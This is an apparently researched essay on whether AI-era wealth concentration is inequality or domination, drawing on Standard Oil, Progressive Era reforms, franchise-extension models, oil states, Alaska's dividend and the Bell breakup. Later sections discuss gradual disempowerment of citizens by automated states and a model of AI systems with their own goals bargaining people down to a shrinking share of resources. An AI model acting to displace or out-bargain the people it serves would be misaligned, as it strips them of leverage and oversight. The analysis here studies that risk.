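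*Titan Agonistes* (2004) tested several explanations and found none satisfactory. It also found that the main events in the case brought shareholders no statistically significant abnormal returns, meaning gains or losses beyond what the rest of the market would predict. If Time was right about the hidden value, Rockefeller may have been nearly as rich before the breakup, and the sales only revealed it. But the order took none of his wealth and let him keep his share of the profits from every part of the old group, so he gained fully from whatever made oil companies more valuable.

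### Did the breakup end Standard Oil's control?

At first the new companies behaved much like the old one. The Federal Trade Commission (1917) found that they had divided the country between them and weren't competing. A fairly small group of investors still owned most of the shares in each one. Together the companies had made about 60 percent of the country's gasoline in 1915.

Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, finds that the breakup of Standard Oil had no discernible effect on oil output or prices. He argues that the company was already losing business to producers in Oklahoma, Texas and California, and its share of refining had indeed dropped below 70 percent by 1911. Crandall had consulted for Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order when he wrote, but the commission's findings for the early years are consistent with his.

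A breakup should be judged by more than prices and output. A small refiner or shopkeeper at Standard Oil's mercy needed another company to deal with, even if the price was the same. The breakup helped him little while one company served each region, but it helped more as the companies' owners and plans diverged. The Rockefellers' control also weakened. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, who had become involved in a bribery scandal. The family held only about 15 percent of the shares, so he had to campaign for other shareholders' votes to win.

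Within two years, the Supreme Court noticed the problem with dividing a company among its existing owners. The Union Pacific railroad had illegally bought 46 percent of a competitor, the Southern Pacific, and proposed to distribute those shares to its own shareholders, as Standard Oil had done. The Court rejected this plan in *United States v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (1913), saying that it would seem to "perpetuate the domination and control" of one railroad over the other.

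Union Pacific's lawyers had argued that its 22,150 shareholders were too scattered to act together. The justices found that 368 of them owned 62.8 percent of the shares. Large shareholders could also buy out the small ones and choose the directors of both railroads. A court that split an AI company today could apply the same test to its founders' voting shares.

The antitrust campaign had limits even when judges accepted that a company was very powerful. In *Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the Sherman Act as banning only undue restraints of trade. In 1920 it relied on this interpretation when it declined to break up U.S. Steel, holding that the law doesn't make mere size an offence. Judges had also used the Sherman Act against striking workers, whose unions were one of the few checks on their employers.

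### When inequality fell

The first income tax was too low to change the distribution of income much. Someone who made $1 million a year owed about 6 percent of it, and only a few percent of families owed anything. Congress raised the top rate to 77 percent to pay for the First World War, then cut it to 25 percent in the 1920s. Piketty and fellow economist Emmanuel Saez used tax returns to estimate how top incomes changed.

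| Year | Share of income going to the top 1 percent, excluding capital gains | Top income tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 18 percent | 7 percent |
| 1920 | 14 percent | 73 percent |
| 1928 | 20 percent | 25 percent |
| 1945 | 11 percent | 94 percent |

By 1928 the richest 1 percent had a larger share of income than before the income tax began. Some of the earlier fall in their share may have been only in reported income, since high tax rates gave rich people a reason to buy tax-exempt bonds or leave profits in their companies.

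Wealth followed a similar path. Saez and Wojciech Kopczuk estimate from estate tax records that the top 1 percent held close to 40 percent of wealth in 1916 and again around 1930, but less than 25 percent by the late 1940s. The Depression and the Second World War destroyed much of rich people's income from capital. Piketty and Saez credit steep income and estate taxes with stopping the rich from rebuilding their fortunes.

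Economists still dispute the figures. Vincent Geloso and colleagues corrected for problems in the early tax data and found lower top income shares before the war and a smaller fall afterwards. On either set of estimates, the Progressive Era itself did little to reduce inequality for long. Its main contribution was the constitutional power to tax incomes, which later governments used to impose much higher rates in an emergency.

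### Did big companies want regulation?

Some historians doubt that the reforms were meant to control big business. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued that large companies wanted federal regulation because they couldn't suppress competition by themselves. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, describes how private cartels kept collapsing as members broke their agreements and new competitors arrived. Federal rules could limit competition more effectively because every company had to obey them.

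This explains some laws better than others. Railroads supported a 1903 law against secret discounts because large shippers had been forcing them to cut their rates. The head of U.S. Steel told Congress in 1911 that he would accept government control of prices. But most railroads opposed the Hepburn Act, and the regulators it strengthened refused them a general rate increase in 1911.

Share prices also count against the strongest version of Kolko's argument. In February 1902 Roosevelt's government unexpectedly announced a suit against Northern Securities, a holding company that controlled competing railroads. Baker and colleagues estimate in their draft that shares in railroads vulnerable to antitrust suits then fell by as much as 4.3 percent relative to shares in other railroads. Investors are unlikely to have sold those shares if they thought Roosevelt was secretly helping the companies.

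Companies could still win over a regulator later. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought it satisfied the public while doing little, and would side with the railroads more as it aged. His prediction was wrong for the years around 1911 but looked better afterwards. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the same commission, which for decades made it hard for new firms to enter the business.

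### The citizens who lost the vote

Between 1890 and 1908, most Southern states rewrote their constitutions or election laws to stop Black citizens from voting, even though Progressive reformers often said they were returning power to the people. The states used poll taxes, literacy tests and rules that let officials decide who was fit to vote. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters dropped from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,300 in 1900 and about 1,300 in 1904.

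Some politicians supported both the ban on corporate campaign gifts and the disfranchisement of Black citizens. Senator Benjamin Tillman of South Carolina sponsored the ban. He had also led the effort to disfranchise his state's Black citizens, and boasted about it in the Senate. He wanted white officials to keep their power over Black citizens even as he tried to free white voters from the power of companies.

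Black Southerners had no effective way to challenge this. Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Alabama, sued in 1902 on behalf of thousands of people whom officials had refused to register. The Supreme Court ruled against him the next year. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a court order would achieve nothing if white Alabamians were determined to keep Black people from voting. He said Giles should ask the political branches for help, but those branches answered to the voters who had excluded him.

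This limited what the other reforms could do for Black Southerners. They could not use the Seventeenth Amendment to vote out a senator who defended segregation, and local officials kept most Black women in the South from using the voting rights they gained under the Nineteenth Amendment. The exclusion also affected who got money. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, who included nearly two-thirds of Black workers. Congress didn't pass an effective law to protect Black Southerners' right to vote until 1965.

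### OpenAI's appeal to the Progressive Era

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper presents these reforms as a model for AI policy. Gardels quotes its claim that the Progressive Era and the New Deal of the 1930s "helped modernize the social contract" through labour protections, safety standards, welfare programmes and education. Fortune reports that Sam Altman compared the paper's proposals to the New Deal in an interview.

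That list omits the era's antitrust suits, its ban on corporate campaign gifts and the direct election of senators. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, similarly criticises OpenAI's paper for never mentioning antitrust. He adds that the historical reforms were binding laws that people won against fierce corporate resistance. He is less convincing when he calls the New Deal's welfare programmes universal, because they excluded some workers.

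Of the twenty proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, about eight, such as the wealth fund and portable benefits, would mainly move income, services or opportunities. About five would limit or share the power to decide: a voice for workers in how employers use AI, audits of the most capable models, company governance that serves the public, limits on governments' use of AI, and public input into how AI behaves. The other seven mostly concern safety, science and energy.

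OpenAI would apply these checks unevenly. It wants clear legal limits on governments and required audits for a narrow set of models, but it would only "encourage" AI companies to change how they govern themselves. A programme closer to the Progressive Era's would split companies, stop them from buying rivals and restrict their political spending, but none of the twenty proposals would do any of these.

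Fortune reports that the political group Leading the Future lobbied against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the group's main donors. The Tillman Act never covered gifts from individuals. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, companies have also been able to spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they don't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them.

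The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* criticises OpenAI's account of history from the opposite, free-market side. It objects that OpenAI treats the Progressive Era and the New Deal as successes when many of their policies failed. The history of trucking regulation partly supports this objection. But it would be hard to call the Seventeenth and Nineteenth Amendments failures, and nobody now seriously proposes repealing them to increase economic growth.

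### Amodei's appeal to Rockefeller and Carnegie

Amodei writes that Rockefeller and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie felt a strong obligation to give back to society, and he sees reviving that spirit as a large part of the solution to concentrated wealth.

Rockefeller donated $530 million during his life, according to Time, including $182 million to the Rockefeller Foundation and $59 million to a medical research institute. Carnegie gave away about $350 million, most of his fortune, and paid for more than 1,600 public libraries in the United States. He also argued for heavy taxes on large estates. Rockefeller gave the rest of his wealth, except for a few million dollars, to his heirs before he died in 1937, so most of it escaped the estate tax.

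But neither man's gifts gave his workers much power. In 1889 Carnegie wrote that a rich man should manage his surplus wealth for the poor because he could do more for them than they could for themselves. Three years later, managers at his steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, cut wages, brought in 300 armed guards and broke the union. Carnegie later gave the area a library. He resembled the kindly master in Pettit's example because he decided both what his workers earned and what gifts they received.

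Carnegie did give up control of his company, but he sold it in 1901 for $480 million to Morgan, who used it to create U.S. Steel. The sale that provided much of the money for Carnegie's libraries also concentrated the steel industry. An AI founder could do the same today by selling her voting shares to a larger competitor and giving the proceeds to charity.

In Rockefeller's case, generosity and domination overlapped in time. His family owned about 40 percent of a Colorado mining company whose managers, with the support of John D. Rockefeller Jr., refused to recognise a union. In April 1914, a year after the Rockefeller Foundation opened, soldiers and company guards attacked the strikers' camp at Ludlow. About twenty people died, including eleven children. The family then set up a system for workers to raise complaints, but the company controlled it.

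Rockefeller had at least offered the public some power over his foundation. He wanted Congress to charter it, and in 1912 his advisers proposed letting a group that included the president, the chief justice and the heads of several universities veto its choice of trustees. Congress could also have closed it down. Critics distrusted anything that came from Standard Oil, and the Senate let the proposal die. New York State then chartered the foundation without those checks. If AI's richest founders want to give away "their power" as well as their money, as Amodei urges, they could offer the public similar checks on their foundations, including those that hold their voting shares.

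## What happens when domination is treated as inequality?

A government that mistakes domination for inequality pays people money but gives them no say over whoever holds power. The payment may leave that power untouched, strengthen it, or give people the means to challenge it. The effect depends largely on why the government keeps paying. One influential theory of how democracy spread implies that elites keep promises of payment only while they face a threat from the public, and AI may remove that threat.

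### Why elites gave people the vote

Rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, even though the new voters were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did this because they feared revolution and poor people would not have believed a promise of money.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. The majority can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps because of a war or a depression. The elite can respond by paying people or by giving them the vote. If it only pays, it has no reason to continue once the threat has passed, whereas the vote lets the majority set taxes for itself every year.

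The difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a payment is worth 1 to the people who receive it, and they value a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment now. A payment guaranteed every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the elite pays now and later pays only in years of threat, which occur with probability q, the promise is worth

1 + 0.9q / (1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9q

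| When people get the payment | What the promise is worth |
|---|---|
| Every year, because they control taxes | 10 |
| Now, and later if they can threaten the elite, which happens half the time | 5.5 |
| Now, and later if they can threaten the elite, which happens a tenth of the time | 1.9 |
| Now, and never again | 1 |

Suppose also that a revolution would be worth 4 to the majority, after the damage it caused. If threats come half the time, people accept the payments, because 5.5 is more than 4. If threats come only a tenth of the time, people would rather revolt than accept 1.9, so the elite has to give them the vote. The dividing line is a threat every third year on average.

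Oddly, this means well-organised people are less likely to win power. They can threaten the elite so often that its payments are fairly reliable, so they settle for money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Otto von Bismarck's government created a welfare state in the 1880s, but parliament still couldn't appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labour movements, and their elites extended the vote.

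Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence is the timing of reform. In 1831, after two decades of riots, the British prime minister Earl Grey proposed extending the vote and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." More riots came shortly before the 1867 reform, which gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War must explain part of that increase.

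Unrest before a reform did not necessarily cause it. Politicians may also have extended the vote to win elections. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election, but the party may have miscalculated. They accept that British women gained the vote mostly because social values had changed, since the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution.

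*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) examined the local assemblies that the tsar's government created in Russia in the 1860s. Peasants got less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the theory predicts. But the way resources were later shared out did not fit the theory's idea that representation guarantees future redistribution.

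A ruler may also refuse to share power even when the alternative is a revolt. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that people who gain some power can use it to demand more. In an invented example, a ruler and the opposition are dividing 10 units of wealth, and a revolt would destroy 2 of them. The opposition now has a 30 percent chance of winning a revolt, so the ruler can expect to keep 70 percent of the remaining 8 units, or 5.6. If sharing power raised the opposition's chance to 70 percent, it could demand 5.6 units and leave the ruler with 4.4, so the ruler would rather fight now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the opposition 3 units to a revolt, but the opposition can't credibly promise not to demand more once it shares power.

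There is reason to expect companies and governments to offer money more readily than control of AI, because a seat on the board, unlike a dividend, might help the recipients take other things too.

### If automation removes the threat

People can threaten an elite today because it needs workers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all those jobs, people might never be able to threaten it again. The elite would then have no selfish reason to concede money or power.

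So the timing of people's demand for power matters. When they can threaten the elite often, its promise to keep paying them is worth 5.5 units, but in the last year in which they can threaten it, the promise is worth only the 1 unit they receive at once. Well-organised people may be the most exposed to this loss, because they have had the best reasons to accept payments instead of power.

Irwin and colleagues similarly urge governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Passing the tax early would help establish it, but a later government could still repeal it or keep the revenue, so people would need enough power to stop that.

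Even the vote might not be enough. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Automated police and soldiers could make excluding them easier. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that whoever controls the army ends elections for good. The guaranteed payment is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6, instead of 10. That is less than the 4 units people could expect from a revolution, so they would also need some control over the army's AI, such as a court that can switch it off.

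The history of women's suffrage is a reason for some optimism, since people sometimes gain power because those who already have it come to think they should share it. But nobody should rely on this if AI will soon make the decision hard to reverse.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the army and run the administration. Governments have therefore had reasons to educate people, give them rights and avoid provoking them too far.

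AI could weaken each of these reasons. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would lose less when its citizens were poor or badly educated. Automated security forces wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it grew. If AI wrote and interpreted the law, people might find the legal system too complicated to use.

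This result can come about even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may automate its army because a rival has. The effects can also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues think life under such a government could seem quite good for a time, with less crime and more efficient public services. Citizens might also receive a basic income. But they would be less and less able to change what the government did, including how much it paid them.

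Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic. They propose companies that people would own but AI agents would run. They consider the objection that these companies could come to control much of the economy, and answer that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that people would still be able to vote for limits on AI.

Retired people are some evidence for this view. Governments don't need pensioners' labour, but pensioners vote in large numbers and many governments treat them well. However, workers who expect to retire one day and soldiers whose parents are pensioners may also help protect them. We don't know whether the vote would protect people equally well if nearly everyone were retired and the soldiers were machines.

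### Are oil states a good comparison?

Oil-rich states are the closest existing example of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely on rent from a resource. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can use their wealth to keep elites and the military loyal, while citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

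Irwin and colleagues go too far when they say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, because most Saudi and Omani citizens are far better off. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages, and many have well-paid government jobs, but they can't vote out the king. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of a state that shares money but not power than of oil making people poor.

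Researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that increases in dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested that such increases made them less so.

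Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. When governments nationalised the industry, they gained control of the money, and dictatorships with oil became less likely to turn into democracies. If this is right, public ownership of AI companies could carry a similar risk in countries whose governments don't already answer to voters.

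The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that oil can sometimes help democracy. Rich people have less to fear from poor voters if the government can pay for schools and hospitals from oil revenue instead of taxing the rich. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites resist democracy, and AI revenue could have the same effect.

Oil revenue doesn't turn every government into a dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Outside China, most leading AI countries are also democracies, so the worst oil dictatorships are less relevant to them. But even the richest oil state needs people to serve in its army and police, and AI could remove that dependence too.

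### Who would keep their leverage?

Automation would take bargaining power from some people sooner than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people bargaining over resources with AI systems that have their own goals. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargaining.

Let θ be the share of its output that the AI could still produce without people. If the AI or its owner doesn't care about people, it will give them at most 1 − θ of all resources, because giving them more would leave it worse off than doing without them. The largest share people can get therefore shrinks as the AI becomes more independent, however rich the economy is.

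Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands. On the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can bargain for that much only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. If it would lose only a tenth, they fall short, unless they can also threaten to do it enough damage. Even when people have enough to offer, they may fall short, because a much stronger bargainer can insist on most of the gains.

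People also need to be hard to replace. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. But a small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can keep getting more than that until the AI hardly needs people at all. Everyone else loses leverage much earlier, though they might keep some if they controlled the supply jointly, as a union does with labour.

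This matters for proposals to tax the owners of chips and pay everyone else. The payments may be secure as long as voters can enforce the tax. If they can't, most people's welfare depends on how the owners choose to treat them. Even generous owners would dominate them, as a kind master dominates a slave.

Mohseni therefore recommends securing commitments while people still have leverage. He assumes that AI will become steadily more independent and that its users will find uses for nearly unlimited resources. If AI stopped short of full independence, or its owners had all the resources they wanted, people could keep more. His argument still shows that a rising average income can hide a loss of power, since a small group may be doing very well while most people are worse off.

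### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from oil wealth for more than forty years, so it is the best test of whether such payments last. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals. According to the Alaska Supreme Court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the amendment was meant to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting large oil revenues.

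The yearly dividend came later. Governor Jay Hammond hoped that people who received a cheque from the fund would defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it. In 1980 the legislature approved dividends that rose with the number of years someone had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newer residents unequally. The state instead paid every eligible resident $1,000 in 1982.

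A formula was supposed to set later dividends. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's total net income over five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500.

In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under this formula. Oil prices had fallen, and lawmakers had not agreed on how to close a deficit of several billion dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but it never held the vote.

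A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature set aside money for dividends automatically, so that no governor could veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the constitution protects the money that goes into the fund but not the income that comes out. Politicians can't spend the fund's principal without another constitutional amendment, but every dividend needs the legislature's approval, and the governor can veto it like other spending.

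Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was the hardest decision he had made as governor, but was necessary to keep paying dividends in future. He dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. The legislature has continued to set the amount itself. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

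The government now depends on the fund too. By October 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion and had sent the government $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs $600 million. Each extra dollar paid to residents leaves one less for schools or roads, unless the state raises taxes or draws more from the fund.

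People who favour AI dividends can point out that Alaska has paid its dividend every year, even when it was short of money. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters rejected using some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to balance the budget. The dividend still has defenders. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting it to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families.

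One governor halved Alaska's dividend despite the support for it. Alaskans could punish politicians for the cut because they already had the vote, which the dividend hadn't given them. Alaska shows that payments can survive for decades in a democracy, but not what would happen if the payer didn't face elections. A constitution could set an AI fund's payment formula so that no governor could cut it alone, but residents would still need an independent court to enforce it.

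### When payments fail, entrench power or help

Payments to dominated people fail as a remedy if they raise incomes but leave the power over those people unchanged, as they would in Keyland. Carnegie's gifts, for example, gave his workers no say over their wages, and the US trial of $1,000 a month found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. Such payments still help, because people keep the money and can try another remedy later.

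Payments entrench power if they make it harder to challenge later, for example because the payer can threaten to stop paying. Mexico's ruling party kept farmers dependent through its control of land and credit. In Venezuela, the government's supporters circulated a list of people who had signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez. A 2011 study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found that signers' earnings then fell by about 5 percent and that they became less likely to have a job. The study concerned jobs rather than cash payments, but an AI system that ran a country's payments could punish opponents in the same way with much less effort.

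Payments can also entrench power by satisfying people who would otherwise demand reform. Paine notes that rulers can use land, housing, education and public jobs to win over opponents without giving them power, and that these benefits can make society more dependent on the state. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and jobs. He did not offer an elected parliament, and the monarchy survived. But his government also banned protests and deployed large numbers of police, so we can't tell how much the spending helped the monarchy survive.

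Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform had a similar effect in South Korea and Taiwan. It reduced inequality and unrest, and both countries remained authoritarian for decades. However, South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s and Taiwan in the 1990s. Kulveit and colleagues think the two governments' investment in education helped bring this about. German workers also kept demanding change despite Bismarck's insurance and pensions, and the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 6 percent in 1881 to 35 percent in 1912. Payments may delay demands for power without ending them, but a delay could be decisive if AI removes people's leverage in the meantime.

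Finally, payments can help people organise. Someone with a basic income can refuse a bad job, and a group with savings can refuse together. In 1889, London's dockers were running out of food during a strike when about £30,000 arrived from Australia. The employers gave in to most of the dockers' demands a few weeks later. The money came from people who wanted the dockers to win, so the employers couldn't cut it off.

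There is little evidence that regular payments from a government do the same. Since the 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared its casino profits equally among its members. Randall Akee and colleagues found in 2020 that children from the poorer families who received this money were more likely to vote as adults, but their parents were not. Another paper on the $1,000-a-month trial found that the money had little effect on how much recipients took part in politics. Voting is only a small part of organising, and neither study tested whether payments help people win control from an employer or a government.

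Even if payments help people organise, they still have to decide what to ask for. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can threaten the elite more often may simply receive money more often. Suppose a union used its members' dividends to pay for a strike against an AI company. If the union won a larger dividend, the company could cut it again once strikes no longer hurt. If the union instead won a veto over account closures and an independent court to enforce the veto, its members would have a better chance of keeping what they had gained.

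## What happens when harmless inequality is treated as domination?

A government may see a few companies growing very rich from AI, wrongly conclude that everyone is at their mercy, and break them up or take them over even though customers and voters could already keep them in check. The country then takes on the drawbacks of dividing power and gets little extra protection. Some drawbacks, such as the expense of training several similar models, may shrink within a few years. Others may last because nobody can recall a stolen AI model, and a government that takes control away from companies may never give it up.

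### When is a gap harmless?

Inequality in Ebbland comes close to being harmless. Its people may resent how far the richest tenth have pulled ahead, but they are better off than before AI and nobody can coerce them. The gap could still become dangerous if one company got so far ahead that its customers had no alternative, so it matters whether new companies can displace the leading ones.

Goldstein and Salib think AI start-ups can overtake a richer rival. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computers than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Over two or three years, four companies had a plausible claim to the best model. Prices also fell, and in August 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 for GPT-5 to read a million tokens, an eighth of what it had charged for its previous best model earlier that year.

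Breaking up a leader might slow this progress by removing the temporary profits that, in Goldstein and Salib's view, reward innovation. They base this view on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics.

But falling prices and better models don't prove that a gap is harmless. Keyland's company could cut its prices every year and still close any account it chose. Ebblanders are safe because they have a switching law, donation limits and elections as well as a competitive market.

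### Training the same model three times

Suppose one company performs 10 billion tasks a year for its customers at $1 each. It spends $1 billion a year on training its model and 40 cents per task on running it. A court splits it into three companies, and each trains its own model. Competition cuts the price to 80 cents, and customers buy 12 billion tasks a year.

| Per year | One company | Three companies together |
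|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Training | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Running the models | $4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Profit | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |

Customers gain about $2.2 billion. They save 20 cents on each of the original 10 billion tasks, and each of the 2 billion extra tasks is worth, on average, about 10 cents more to them than they pay. The owners lose $3.2 billion, so the country is $1 billion worse off. Most people gain because they are customers and not owners, but a tax on the owners could have given customers the same money without the extra training.

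The price cut mainly moves money from owners to customers. Only the extra tasks add to the country's total. They are worth $1 billion after running costs, but the extra training costs $2 billion. The breakup would pay for itself if training a model cost less than $500 million.

The companies would reach that point in eight months if the cost of matching an existing model halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib use. But the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months, according to an Epoch AI analysis that they also cite. Repeated training therefore grows more expensive for companies that want to lead, though it is a small cost for those content to match existing models.

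Splitting up the fifth company in Ebbland would hardly lower the price, because the other four already keep it down. The split would duplicate training costs for little benefit. The successors could avoid most of the duplication by training one model together and competing to adapt and sell it, but they would then all depend on whoever ran the training.

### Did antitrust remedies slow innovation at Bell?

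Breakups might also damage research. The best test is the Bell System, AT&T's US telephone monopoly, whose laboratories invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government made Bell share its patents in 1956 and broke it up in 1984.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made Bell's equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it considered Bell vital to national defence. In the 1956 settlement, Bell stayed whole but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and keep out of other industries.

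Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' new patents cited the patents that Bell had to license. Over five years, these citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. They rose 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and find a lasting increase in innovation.

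The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell a telephone to.

The 1984 breakup dealt with this problem by separating the local telephone companies from AT&T's long-distance and equipment businesses and requiring the local companies to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. After the breakup, US inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts, or 1,065 extra patents. The plausible range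 is 7 to 31 percent.

Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell's laboratories. To estimate how much Bell would have patented if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to match Bell's earlier patenting. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24 percent. But in a similar comparison using only the most cited patents, they filed about 16 more a year. Patenting by other companies rose by more than Bell's overall patenting fell, and over a third of the total increase came from firms that had never patented before.

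Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because companies may file more of them just to protect themselves from new competitors. But other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect after the breakup of Standard Oil, when patents in oil technologies rose about 15 percent.

These results are strong evidence that breakups don't always harm innovation. But Bell and Standard Oil were accused of shutting out competitors, and much of the gain in innovation came from inventors who could now reach customers. If Ebbland's companies shut nobody out, breaking them up would not give inventors any new access to customers.

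The 1956 settlement is better evidence about a harmless gap, because it encouraged innovation in industries where Bell wasn't competing with anyone. However, regulators set Bell's prices to give it a steady return on its investments, so it could keep paying for research after giving the results away. An AI company forced to give away every new model would have no such return to pay for its research.

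### Would a milder rule have been enough?

Crandall collected 336 civil monopolization cases that the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Judges imposed structural remedies, such as breakups, in 95 of them. He examined the most important of these cases and found little evidence that structural remedies had increased competition or output or lowered prices, except in the AT&T case.

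Even there, he calls the breakup "overkill". He thinks long-distance competition grew because local companies had to connect rivals' calls as easily as AT&T's, and that regulators could have required this without breaking up AT&T. He compares the United States with two countries that did not break up their telephone companies.

| Country | Breakup? | Equal connection for rivals? | Rivals' share of long-distance calls |
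|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in 1984 | Yes | 10 percent of revenue in 1984, 35 percent in 1990 |
| Canada | No | Yes, soon after opening the market in 1992 | 35 percent of minutes in 1999 |
| United Kingdom | No | No | About 27 percent in 1998, after more than a decade of competition |

The American breakup also needed constant supervision. The court had to decide where each company could do business and even whether research counted as manufacturing. The companies asked for 35 to 40 exemptions a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996.

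Technology can change completely during an antitrust case. In 1969 the US government sued IBM for monopolizing computers. By the time it dropped the case in 1982, IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began. An AI company's products could change that much in a year or two.

Canada's success weakens the case for the AT&T breakup but doesn't settle it. US regulators had spent years trying to make Bell connect its competitors, and Bell used every hearing to delay. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the breakup produced innovation that those efforts had not. But the breakup and the equal-connection rule came together, so their 19 percent figure doesn't separate the two effects. For AI, a milder remedy than a breakup might require a cloud company to serve rival developers on equal terms. This would change little if the company already does so.

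### Do more competitors cut more corners?

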